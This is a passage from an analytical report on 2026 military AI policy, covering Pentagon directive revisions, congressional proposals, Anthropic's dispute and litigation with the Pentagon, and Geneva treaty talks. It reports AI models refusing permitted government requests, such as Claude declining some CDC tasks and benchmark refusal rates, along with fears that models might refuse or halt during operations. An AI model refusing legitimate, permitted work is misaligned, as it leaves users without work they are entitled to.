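The memorandum does not say which parts of the directive should change. It calls for AI that respects the chain of command, keeps commanders accountable and works reliably, and much of the 2023 text would already satisfy that. But it also says that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes the memorandum as a sweeping revision of the previous administration's guardrails on military AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in June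 to ask what the Pentagon was considering, and had not received an answer when he spoke to NOTUS about a week later.

Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update, because he trusts the armed forces to insist on weapons that work. Soldiers don't want a munition that could hit them, but this incentive protects civilians less well. A drone that destroys every launcher and occasionally hits a civilian lorry may look reliable to the unit that uses it.

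### Faster approval and fewer checks

Pressure on the directive began before Trump's order. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for defence contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the strategy as one of three memoranda that set an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed.

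The strategy has a section on "responsible AI", a phrase the Pentagon had used since 2020 for its five principles. In the new section, the phrase mostly means models that give objective answers, without ideological tuning or supplier limits on lawful military uses. The strategy requires an "any lawful use" clause in AI contracts, which would stop suppliers from adding such limits. Although the secretary has given "responsible" a different emphasis, the 2023 directive still requires reviewers to check weapons against the old principles, including that people must be able to switch off a system that misbehaves.

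The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless a statute imposes it (GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*). The senior review comes from a directive, not a statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive it for an AI weapon without using the directive's own waiver clause. There is no public sign that it has done so.

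The Pentagon's 2027 budget request shows the same priorities. It asked for about 240 times the previous year's funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and proposed cutting the operational testing office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Under the directive, this office sets standards for realistic tests and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them. Hegseth had already cut the office's staff by about half in 2025.

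The offices that work to prevent civilian deaths have also shrunk. In early 2025 the Pentagon moved to close its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had required a few years earlier. The law made the centre hard to abolish but did not fix the size of its staff, and civilian protection teams were deeply cut before US missiles hit the school in Minab.

Hegseth has been building organisations to buy and use drones. In July he created a single manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In November he issued guidance to shorten the approval of weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many of those weapons would be exempt from the senior review anyway, because they defend people against unmanned aircraft.

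The largest change is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. A four-star officer would lead it and bring the services' scattered drone projects together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November plan to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command operating by 1 October. Congress must authorise a new combatant command of this kind. According to the plan, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

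The new command is supposed to have "service-like authorities", which may include buying its own weapons. The directive requires the armed services, the special operations command and the Pentagon's agencies to submit weapons for review. It also covers the other combatant commands' use of weapons, but doesn't require them to submit weapons for review, because they normally don't develop any. An updated directive would have to extend this requirement to the new command, or its weapons might be fielded without anyone clearly responsible for requesting a review.

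### The Pentagon's case for speed

Trump argues in his memorandum that rivals are building autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight, and that AI can make attacks more precise and spare civilians. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era". Hegseth compares cheap drones to the English longbows that beat armoured French knights at Agincourt in 1415.

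The war in Ukraine supports part of this. Both sides continually change their drones and jammers, and a review process designed for an aircraft that takes ten years to build would approve a drone only after the enemy had learned to defeat it. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, expects the rules themselves to be out of date within six months of their adoption.

But the directive sets no minimum length for a review. If reviews take too long, the Pentagon could hire more testers and lawyers to speed them up without dropping any checks. Cutting the testing office while multiplying the drone budget makes it more likely that each drone will either wait longer or get less testing. Less testing is the more likely outcome, because a board is looking for barriers to remove.

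### What a statute would change

The deputy secretary of defense can revise the directive by signing a new version, without a vote in Congress. Ashton Carter signed the first version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), and Kathleen Hicks approved the second. A civilian whose house Merlin hits cannot go to court to enforce the directive, which is an instruction from the Pentagon to its own staff. Trump's memorandum ends with the usual clause stating that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government.

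Passing or repealing a statute takes a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. If a statute required the senior review, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it. Congress could also demand records and withhold money from a weapon that had not undergone its required tests. A statute would not necessarily help the owner of the house, because American courts rarely examine decisions about whom the military attacks. The Pentagon can also keep an office that the law requires but leave it with few staff, as it did with the civilian protection centre.

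### The 2026 proposals in Congress

Several members of Congress, most of them Democrats, introduced bills on military AI in the weeks around Trump's memorandum. They pursued their ideas mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the yearly law that sets defence policy. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep people in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a broader bill on 8 June.

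The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the act two days later, and the Republican majority accepted most of the Coons–Reed text, along with large parts of a bill by Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The draft of 10 June 2026 is a committee text, at a stage before the vote of the full Senate and before negotiators from the two houses agree on a common version. According to the Arms Control Association, it would:

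- require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, in Kelly's phrase, "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force;
- write the directive's review process into law and add criteria for testing;
- require that people can supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control;
- require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target;
- set up a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
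- forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The committee left other proposals out of the draft. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had wanted to ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons as well as from launching them. The committee also left out more specific protections against domestic surveillance. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) argues that important gaps in civilian protection remain.

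The draft doesn't ban autonomous weapons either. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology, and NOTUS points out that the draft never explains what human judgment should look like in practice. But it could still be much stricter than the directive for a weapon like Merlin. When a munition's radio link is jammed, an operator can't supervise it, stop it or take manual control. If the draft means that these functions must work throughout the flight, Merlin would be illegal in the conditions the Army wants it for. If they only have to work while the link holds, the Army could buy Merlin with few changes.

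The duty to keep records would also affect the design. Merlin explodes when it hits its target, which would destroy the only record of its choice unless it had already sent the data or another drone had watched the attack. Engineers could partly solve this by having Merlin transmit a picture and the basis for its choice in the last second before impact, though jamming might block that too. Investigators would then have a record of at least some attacks, and the law would give Congress grounds to ask why the other records were missing.

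## Anthropic and the Pentagon: can a supplier limit military use?

A company that sells AI to a military can write its own limits into the contract. Unlike the officials who review weapons under the Pentagon's directive, the company is outside the chain of command and can refuse to deliver. Google gave up a military contract in 2018. In 2026, Anthropic tried to keep its military business while forbidding two uses of its model, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security.

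### Google's pledge

Google was an early contractor on Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video project. In April 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. In June the company announced that it would let the contract lapse the following year. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that broke international norms, though it would still work with armed forces on other things.

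The protest got Google out of Maven, but other contractors took over the work. Google had made its pledge to the public, not to a customer or a regulator, so nobody could enforce it. On 4 February 2025, less than seven years after making the pledge, Google deleted the passage on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who had signed the 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, explained the change in a blog post with his colleague James Manyika. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values.

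### The two uses Anthropic forbade

The fullest account of the Anthropic dispute is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August after both sides had filed their evidence.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's language model, Claude, in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon received Claude Gov, a version for national-security users, through other companies' platforms. The department cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

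Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for the public. It allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, for example. But it always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Neither ban covered targeting-support systems in which a person makes the decision, so Maven could use Claude without an obvious breach.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January 2026 strategy then required an "any lawful use" clause in the department's AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

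### The deadline and the ban

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft clauses for three months. Lin found the private talks respectful throughout. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also said other suppliers had never raised them and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept.

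Hegseth threatened either to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Lin pointed out that the threats contradict each other, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then issued an order to designate the company. He added that no firm doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

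Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, under two statutes. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Claude. On 9 March Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington, because Congress assigned challenges under one of the statutes to the federal appeals court in Washington.

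### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic objected to the use of Claude in lethal autonomous warfare, with Amodei telling the Pentagon that the model was not yet reliable enough given the harm a mistake could cause. He also said publicly that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, so Anthropic could lift this limit as models improved. Test results support his concern about reliability. In WARBENCH, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the laws of war more often than its main rivals but still broke them in about one in twelve cases where a legal limit applied.

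Anthropic objected to the state of surveillance law, which it believed "was not written to address" the kinds of surveillance that AI makes possible. For example, US agencies can buy location records that data brokers have gathered from phones. When people had to read such records themselves, no agency had the staff to study those of millions of citizens. A language model could combine them into a file on each person, and nothing in an "any lawful use" clause would prevent it. Better models would make this problem worse, so Anthropic had no reason to expect this limit to lapse.

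Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It argued that giving up the two limits would contradict the company's founding purpose.

### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon's main principle was that the government decides how the country fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. On this account, the department objected to needing a company's permission, regardless of what the military planned to do.

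The principle that the government, not its suppliers, should make military decisions deserves weight, because voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove Amodei. If suppliers can set limits, another one might forbid strikes on a country where it does business. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon. Anthropic's position was that a seller can still decide what it sells, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

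Michael set out the operational case in a four-page memo of 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if it thought somebody had crossed its limits, and that new versions might contain hidden biases. He also wrote that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later said this referred to a December meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. If that is accurate, it was a poor offer, because people planning an urgent strike cannot wait to reach a company by phone.

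The memo also cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the court, the operation was the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the contractor was Palantir (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). Before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to this use of Claude.

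Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates operational uncertainty. This argument is more persuasive than the fear of sabotage, because "lethal autonomous warfare" has no agreed boundary. If Claude helped plan the swarm in Tan's example, whose drones must search for scattered tanks, a commander could not easily tell whether the contract allowed it. The parties could have reduced this uncertainty with a better definition, and they were still exchanging drafts when Hegseth acted.

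### A limit the supplier could not enforce

Anthropic restricts Claude in three ways. It trains the model to avoid certain kinds of harm. It monitors the commercial version for misuse with software that can intervene. It also has customers agree to a usage policy.

Lin found that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit" for the Pentagon. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it, and could not read the Pentagon's prompts or directly see how the military used its model. Claude Gov's monitoring software recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the software could not block anything. Once the model was running on a Pentagon system, the company could not alter it or shut it down.

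If an officer used Claude to sort through Americans' phone records, Anthropic would find out only from a contractor, a journalist or a whistleblower. It could then sue for breach of contract or decline to supply the next version, but the old one would keep working. Even asking how the military uses Claude can be awkward. In the Venezuelan episode, the Pentagon later cited the executive's question as a reason to distrust the company.

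Training is a different kind of limit, because it can make a model refuse a request that the contract allows. The D.C. Circuit appeals court relied on this in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), where the majority noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners to resolve the problem.

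Training a model to be cautious is a poor substitute for the contract's limits. The model receives the same request to pick out the military trucks in 10,000 photographs whether an analyst or a drone will act on the answer. It could therefore help with a use the contract forbids, or refuse a permitted one because the request sounds alarming.

Other companies' models also refuse requests. In WARBENCH, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as many scenarios as Claude did. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that only the Pentagon's professed lack of trust set Anthropic apart.

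### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

The two statutes sound alike but differ in a few words that decided much of the litigation.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
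| Which court ruled | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August 2026 | Lost 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

Congress passed Section 3252 after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified Pentagon networks, according to Lawfare, a website on national-security law. Lin held that the section covers covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. A supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or being stubborn about a contract. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude in the ordinary way.

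She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters only asserted that none were available. The Pentagon's own rules called for a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but it came instead from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

The Pentagon's account of the danger had changed too. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic explained that it had no access to deployed models, he wrote only about the risk of tampering in new versions.

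In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote for the majority that the 2018 act requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes their statement that the act's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, which the majority thought could amount to manipulating a product in a way that denies the Pentagon some of the product's functions. Anthropic replied that it had no "kill switch". The majority answered that the military cannot keep using old models forever, so it would always depend on the next round of training.

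Katsas also raised the "deeply sobering prospect" that over-restricted models could shut down and cause operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it refers to deliberately subversive and deceptive conduct. On her reading, the act does not cover a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or face the same label.

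The text gives each side some support. Congress applied "maliciously" to one verb but not to "manipulate", which favours the majority. But the majority's reading has no obvious limit, because every AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), and that description also fits whatever model replaces Claude. The tech industry association CCIA complained that the ruling widens the range of conduct that counts as a risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position (CCIA, *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

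The majority's worry about new versions is reasonable in itself. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before using it, and Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate. But tests miss rare behaviour. If a model refuses one relevant task in 1,000, the chance that 1,000 independent tests never trigger a refusal is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$$

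A flaw that appears only in one unusual situation would be even harder to find. The risk justifies careful testing and a backup supplier, no matter which company built the model.

### The same evidence, read two ways

The different definitions explain why one designation was struck down and the other was left in place. The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. But the two courts disagreed on Anthropic's constitutional claims, even though they considered much the same events.

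Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. She cited Hegseth's attack on its "sanctimonious rhetoric" and Michael's statement in a memo that the risk had grown as the company became hostile "through the press". The restrictions had been in place for two years without objection, and the public announcement came before officials had prepared any formal findings. The majority on the Washington court accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

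Both motives may have played a part. The refusal explains why the Pentagon wanted a different supplier, but not why it would forbid a catering firm with an army contract to buy Claude for its own accounts. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for that order. The Washington court was reviewing a narrower measure, so its finding is easier to defend.

The courts also disagreed about notice. Lin held that before acting against a company it considers a danger, the government must normally explain why and hear the company's answer. In her view, Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about access to deployed models. The majority in Washington accepted that the Pentagon needed to move quickly. It held that any error was harmless, because the Pentagon sent Anthropic its evidence on 19 March and rejected the company's reply on 3 June.

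### Where the cases stand

Lin's ruling removed Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's wider boycott and the designation under Section 3252. The designation under the 2018 act still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems and bars contractors from using it on defence contracts, as MeriTalk explained in April when the same court refused to suspend that designation. Some contractors may go further than the law requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

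On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that an American company had received less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations get (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

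The government had also appealed Lin's temporary order from March, which blocked the ban. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal, which is before a different court in San Francisco, until the Washington court ruled.

### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement within hours of the ban. The part of the contract it published lets the department use its models "for all lawful purposes", but says the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This clause probably allows any weapon that Directive 3000.09 permits, and the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. The clause is therefore probably weaker than Anthropic's limit, though the two sound similar.

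After criticism, OpenAI added a sentence in March barring anyone from "intentionally" using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. This goes further than an "any lawful use" clause alone. But because of the word "intentionally", the ban may not cover information about Americans that an agency collects while looking for something else, which was one of Anthropic's concerns.

OpenAI also relied on technical controls. It said it would run the models only in the cloud, with its own safety software, and would not install them on devices such as drones. Cleared OpenAI staff would help oversee the work. If these controls operate as described, OpenAI can see and stop more than Anthropic could. That is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's fear that a supplier might interrupt an operation, and it suggests that Hegseth cared more about a supplier's contractual right to refuse a use than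 about its technical ability to block one. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press obtained.

Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work days before the ban. Google followed in April, according to press reports, with an agreement that allowed "any lawful government purpose". The agreement reportedly included a statement that the AI "should not be used" for mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Google could therefore object to such uses but could do little to stop them.

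Employees at these companies objected, with less success than in 2018. In February, hundreds at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to hold to Anthropic's two limits. OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the Pentagon deal. Thirty-eight people from major AI companies told Lin's court that the ban discouraged professional debate about the technology's risks, and employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in Washington. In April, hundreds of Google staff asked Pichai to reject classified military work, but Google signed a deal to do it anyway.

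### Does one refusal change anything?

The substitution argument holds that a supplier's refusal achieves little, because the army will buy the same thing elsewhere, perhaps from a less careful company. Suppose there are *n* capable suppliers and each refuses a demand with probability *q*. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is

$$q^n$$

If four suppliers are each as likely to refuse as to accept, the chance that all four refuse is about 6%. If the threat of a designation cuts each one's chance of refusing to 20%, the chance that all four refuse falls to 0.16%. The events of 2026 are consistent with this, since the Pentagon had another supplier within hours. But companies do not really decide independently. A law, a shared industry standard or a staff protest at several firms could lead them all to refuse together.

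Signing a replacement contract is much quicker than replacing the product. Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to replace Claude, which Just Security, a law and policy website, pointed out was "extensively deployed" in military and intelligence systems. The war with Iran began the day after the ban, while Maven still used Claude. In April the appeals court described the case as one about "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

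Civilian agencies found it easier to stop using Claude. The Treasury removed it within a week, and a contractor serving the Food and Drug Administration switched to a competing model. But trade associations told Lin's court that some of their members would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government to keep their Pentagon contracts. In the summer, government lawyers were still arguing that nobody had terminated Anthropic's federal contracts, though Lin's temporary order accounts for some of that delay.

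The government apparently did not want a substitute for one Anthropic model, Mythos, which the company announced in April and offered to selected users for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began using it that month. A supplier has more bargaining power while its model can do something that no rival's can, but in AI such leads may last only months.

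Replacing Claude was therefore slow and expensive, but the delay affected work that Anthropic had been willing to support, such as intelligence analysis. The court records contain no evidence that the Pentagon was using Claude for either forbidden purpose or planned to. Anthropic's refusal meant that insisting on the clause brought the Pentagon delay and expense, but it is unknown whether the refusal prevented any autonomous attack or act of surveillance.

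Refusal also cost Anthropic, which feared losing 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. Government lawyers pointed out that its revenue had kept growing, but Lin gave this little weight because her order had already blocked most of the measures. Hegseth's wider boycott would have made refusal far more expensive by forcing commercial customers that also work for the military to choose between the military and Anthropic.

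Some reasons for refusing hold even if another supplier would step in. Like the Bristol laboratory that turns down weapons projects, a company may not want to take part. A company that refuses publicly also informs legislators of a clause they might otherwise never have seen. If Anthropic was right that language models are too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, a rival's model would probably be too unreliable as well, so the Pentagon would have reason to heed the warning whichever company supplied the software.

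The argument that a supplier's refusal makes little difference is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot use a large model in a data centre, and the attack drones in Ukraine find targets with small programs on cheap chips, which many companies can supply. Surveillance of a whole population means reading enormous numbers of messages and records, which large language models do well. Only a few companies make the best models, so if they all refused, they could delay mass surveillance far more than they could delay autonomous drones.

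## The Geneva talks on a treaty

Anthropic's terms could bind only its own customers, and the Pentagon's directive covers only American forces. A treaty could bind many armies at once, so enemies who would each hold back if the other did could agree to do so. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026 they agreed to draft a text, but they did not agree on whether it will be binding.

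### How one state can stop the CCW

The CCW dates from 1980 and is a framework for separate protocols, each with rules for one kind of weapon. It has five so far, including ones on mines and blinding lasers, and one on autonomous weapons would be the sixth, as Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. A state that joins the CCW must accept at least two protocols and can decline the others. A new protocol takes effect once 20 states have accepted it, and it binds only the states that accept it.

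The 128 parties decide by consensus. The chair presents a proposal and asks whether any state objects. A state that dislikes it can let it pass by staying silent, but a single objection defeats it. The same rule applies to procedure, so one state can block the agenda and keep a meeting from formally starting its work. Many other international bodies would settle such a dispute by majority vote. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, quoted in Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (2026), writes that consensus has gradually turned from an aspiration into a requirement.

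Consensus gives each state a veto over new CCW protocols, but a state that can decline to join a protocol doesn't need a veto to avoid new obligations. The veto lets it stop other states from making rules for themselves within the CCW. A military power has some reason to do this, because its allies and arms customers might join the protocol, and critics would judge its attacks by the new standard. Supporters of consensus usually argue that rules on weapons achieve little without the states that have the weapons.

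### From the first meetings to a draft

In November 2013 the parties decided to hold informal expert meetings, which ran from 2014 to 2016. A formal group of governmental experts took over in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, people stay responsible for decisions to use them, and states should guard against hacking and theft by terrorists. Another principle is that the machines should not be treated as if they were human. The principles do not require states to give up any weapon, and they do not specify how closely a person must control an autonomous one.

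At the 2021 review conference, many states asked to negotiate a treaty, but Russia, the United States and India were among those that opposed it, so the parties agreed only to more discussion. In March 2022 Russia refused to accept the expert group's agenda, and the group had to meet informally.

In 2023 the parties gave the group a more definite task, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The word "instrument" covers both a treaty and a list of voluntary guidelines. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this draft. A year later more than 70 states did, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66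 parties to the CCW among them.

### Prohibit some weapons, restrict the others

Many of the proposals in Geneva would prohibit autonomous weapons that no army could use acceptably and restrict how armies use the rest. The disagreement is over which weapons to prohibit.

The expert group's report of May 2023, adopted by consensus, relies on existing law to determine which weapons are prohibited. States must not use a weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or cannot otherwise be used lawfully. With other weapons, they should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and train the operators. The prohibition changes little, because such weapons are already unlawful and each state judges its own. The restrictions are more specific, but an army can still choose whether to limit an operation to ten minutes or ten hours.

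The ICRC's proposal, first set out in 2021, prohibits more. It would ban all autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Armies could use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians are present. They would also have to limit the time, area and scale of use, and ensure that a person can supervise the weapon and switch it off.

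Some examples show how much the two versions differ. Merlin, the hypothetical munition from the discussion of the Pentagon's directive, hunts air-defence vehicles for up to 30 minutes, usually without a radio link.

| Weapon | Expert group's 2023 report | ICRC's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that fires at missiles on the open sea while a sailor watches | Allowed | Allowed |
| Merlin, over a deserted stretch of the front | Allowed, if the army limits its targets, time and area | Probably not allowed, because nobody can stop it once the link fails |
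| Merlin, over farmland where people still live | Allowed, if the army can meet the rules on distinction and proportionality | Not allowed |
| Sentry gun that fires at people by itself | Allowed, if the army can use it lawfully | Banned |
| Drone whose targets change unpredictably as it learns | Banned only if no lawful use is possible | Banned |

The ICRC's version would be much easier for outsiders to apply to the sentry gun. They would only need to know that it targets people by itself, not whether it could be used lawfully. But the rule would also forbid a gun guarding an empty minefield where only enemy soldiers could plausibly appear. The ICRC accepts this because it doubts that sensors can reliably recognise people who are surrendering or wounded.

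### What human control would require

Campaigners and the ICRC want a treaty that requires meaningful human control. The term spread through the Geneva talks after the British organisation Article 36 proposed it in 2013, partly because states could support it before they agreed on what it meant. The ICRC's proposed restrictions give the term a more specific meaning. The user has to know what the weapon will do, keep it within a limited time and place, and be able to intervene.

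The chair's drafts used a longer phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Delegates were still arguing over its meaning in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). American policy uses "judgment" and campaigners use "control", and the two words can lead to different results. An officer who plans carefully before launching Merlin has exercised judgment, but it is much less certain that the officer has control after jamming cuts the link. "Context-appropriate" is as flexible as "appropriate" in the Pentagon's directive, so an army could argue that its context requires very little judgment or control.

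### The September 2026 text

The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, the day before the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough because the group agreed by consensus on elements of an instrument, but is less happy with the report's definition of autonomous weapons.

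Earlier drafts had described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and other components. Under that wording, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not belong to the weapon, since the battery can fire without it. The final version requires only that the components operate together. The chair said the meaning had not changed. Sari doubts this, because in a modern network one sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it and any of several weapons may attack it. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so states may not be able to list the parts of the autonomous weapon in advance. They might then have to conduct an Article 36 review of equipment that is not itself a weapon. A system like Maven could be a component if it passed targets straight to a drone that could attack without further approval.

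The definition also covers only systems that can attack in a way that "results in loss of life". A munition that destroys an unattended radar kills nobody, but it would kill the crew if they were there. Since the definition depends on what a system can do, the munition probably counts, though its maker could argue otherwise.

Løvold, whose newsletter favours a treaty, writes that American and Russian representatives got widely supported provisions deleted or weakened before the group adopted the report. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), regrets that the report does not reflect all the progress made, but considers it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

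### Three views of what the law lacks

States that want binding rules argue that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting. The general rules require the user of an autonomous weapon to foresee its strikes, but they set no maximum area or duration, and they do not forbid machines that target people. A treaty could set those limits and ban those machines, and it would be harder to abandon than a promise such as Google's pledge on weapons. Brazil's delegate argued in November that states were already late, because armies were using these weapons.

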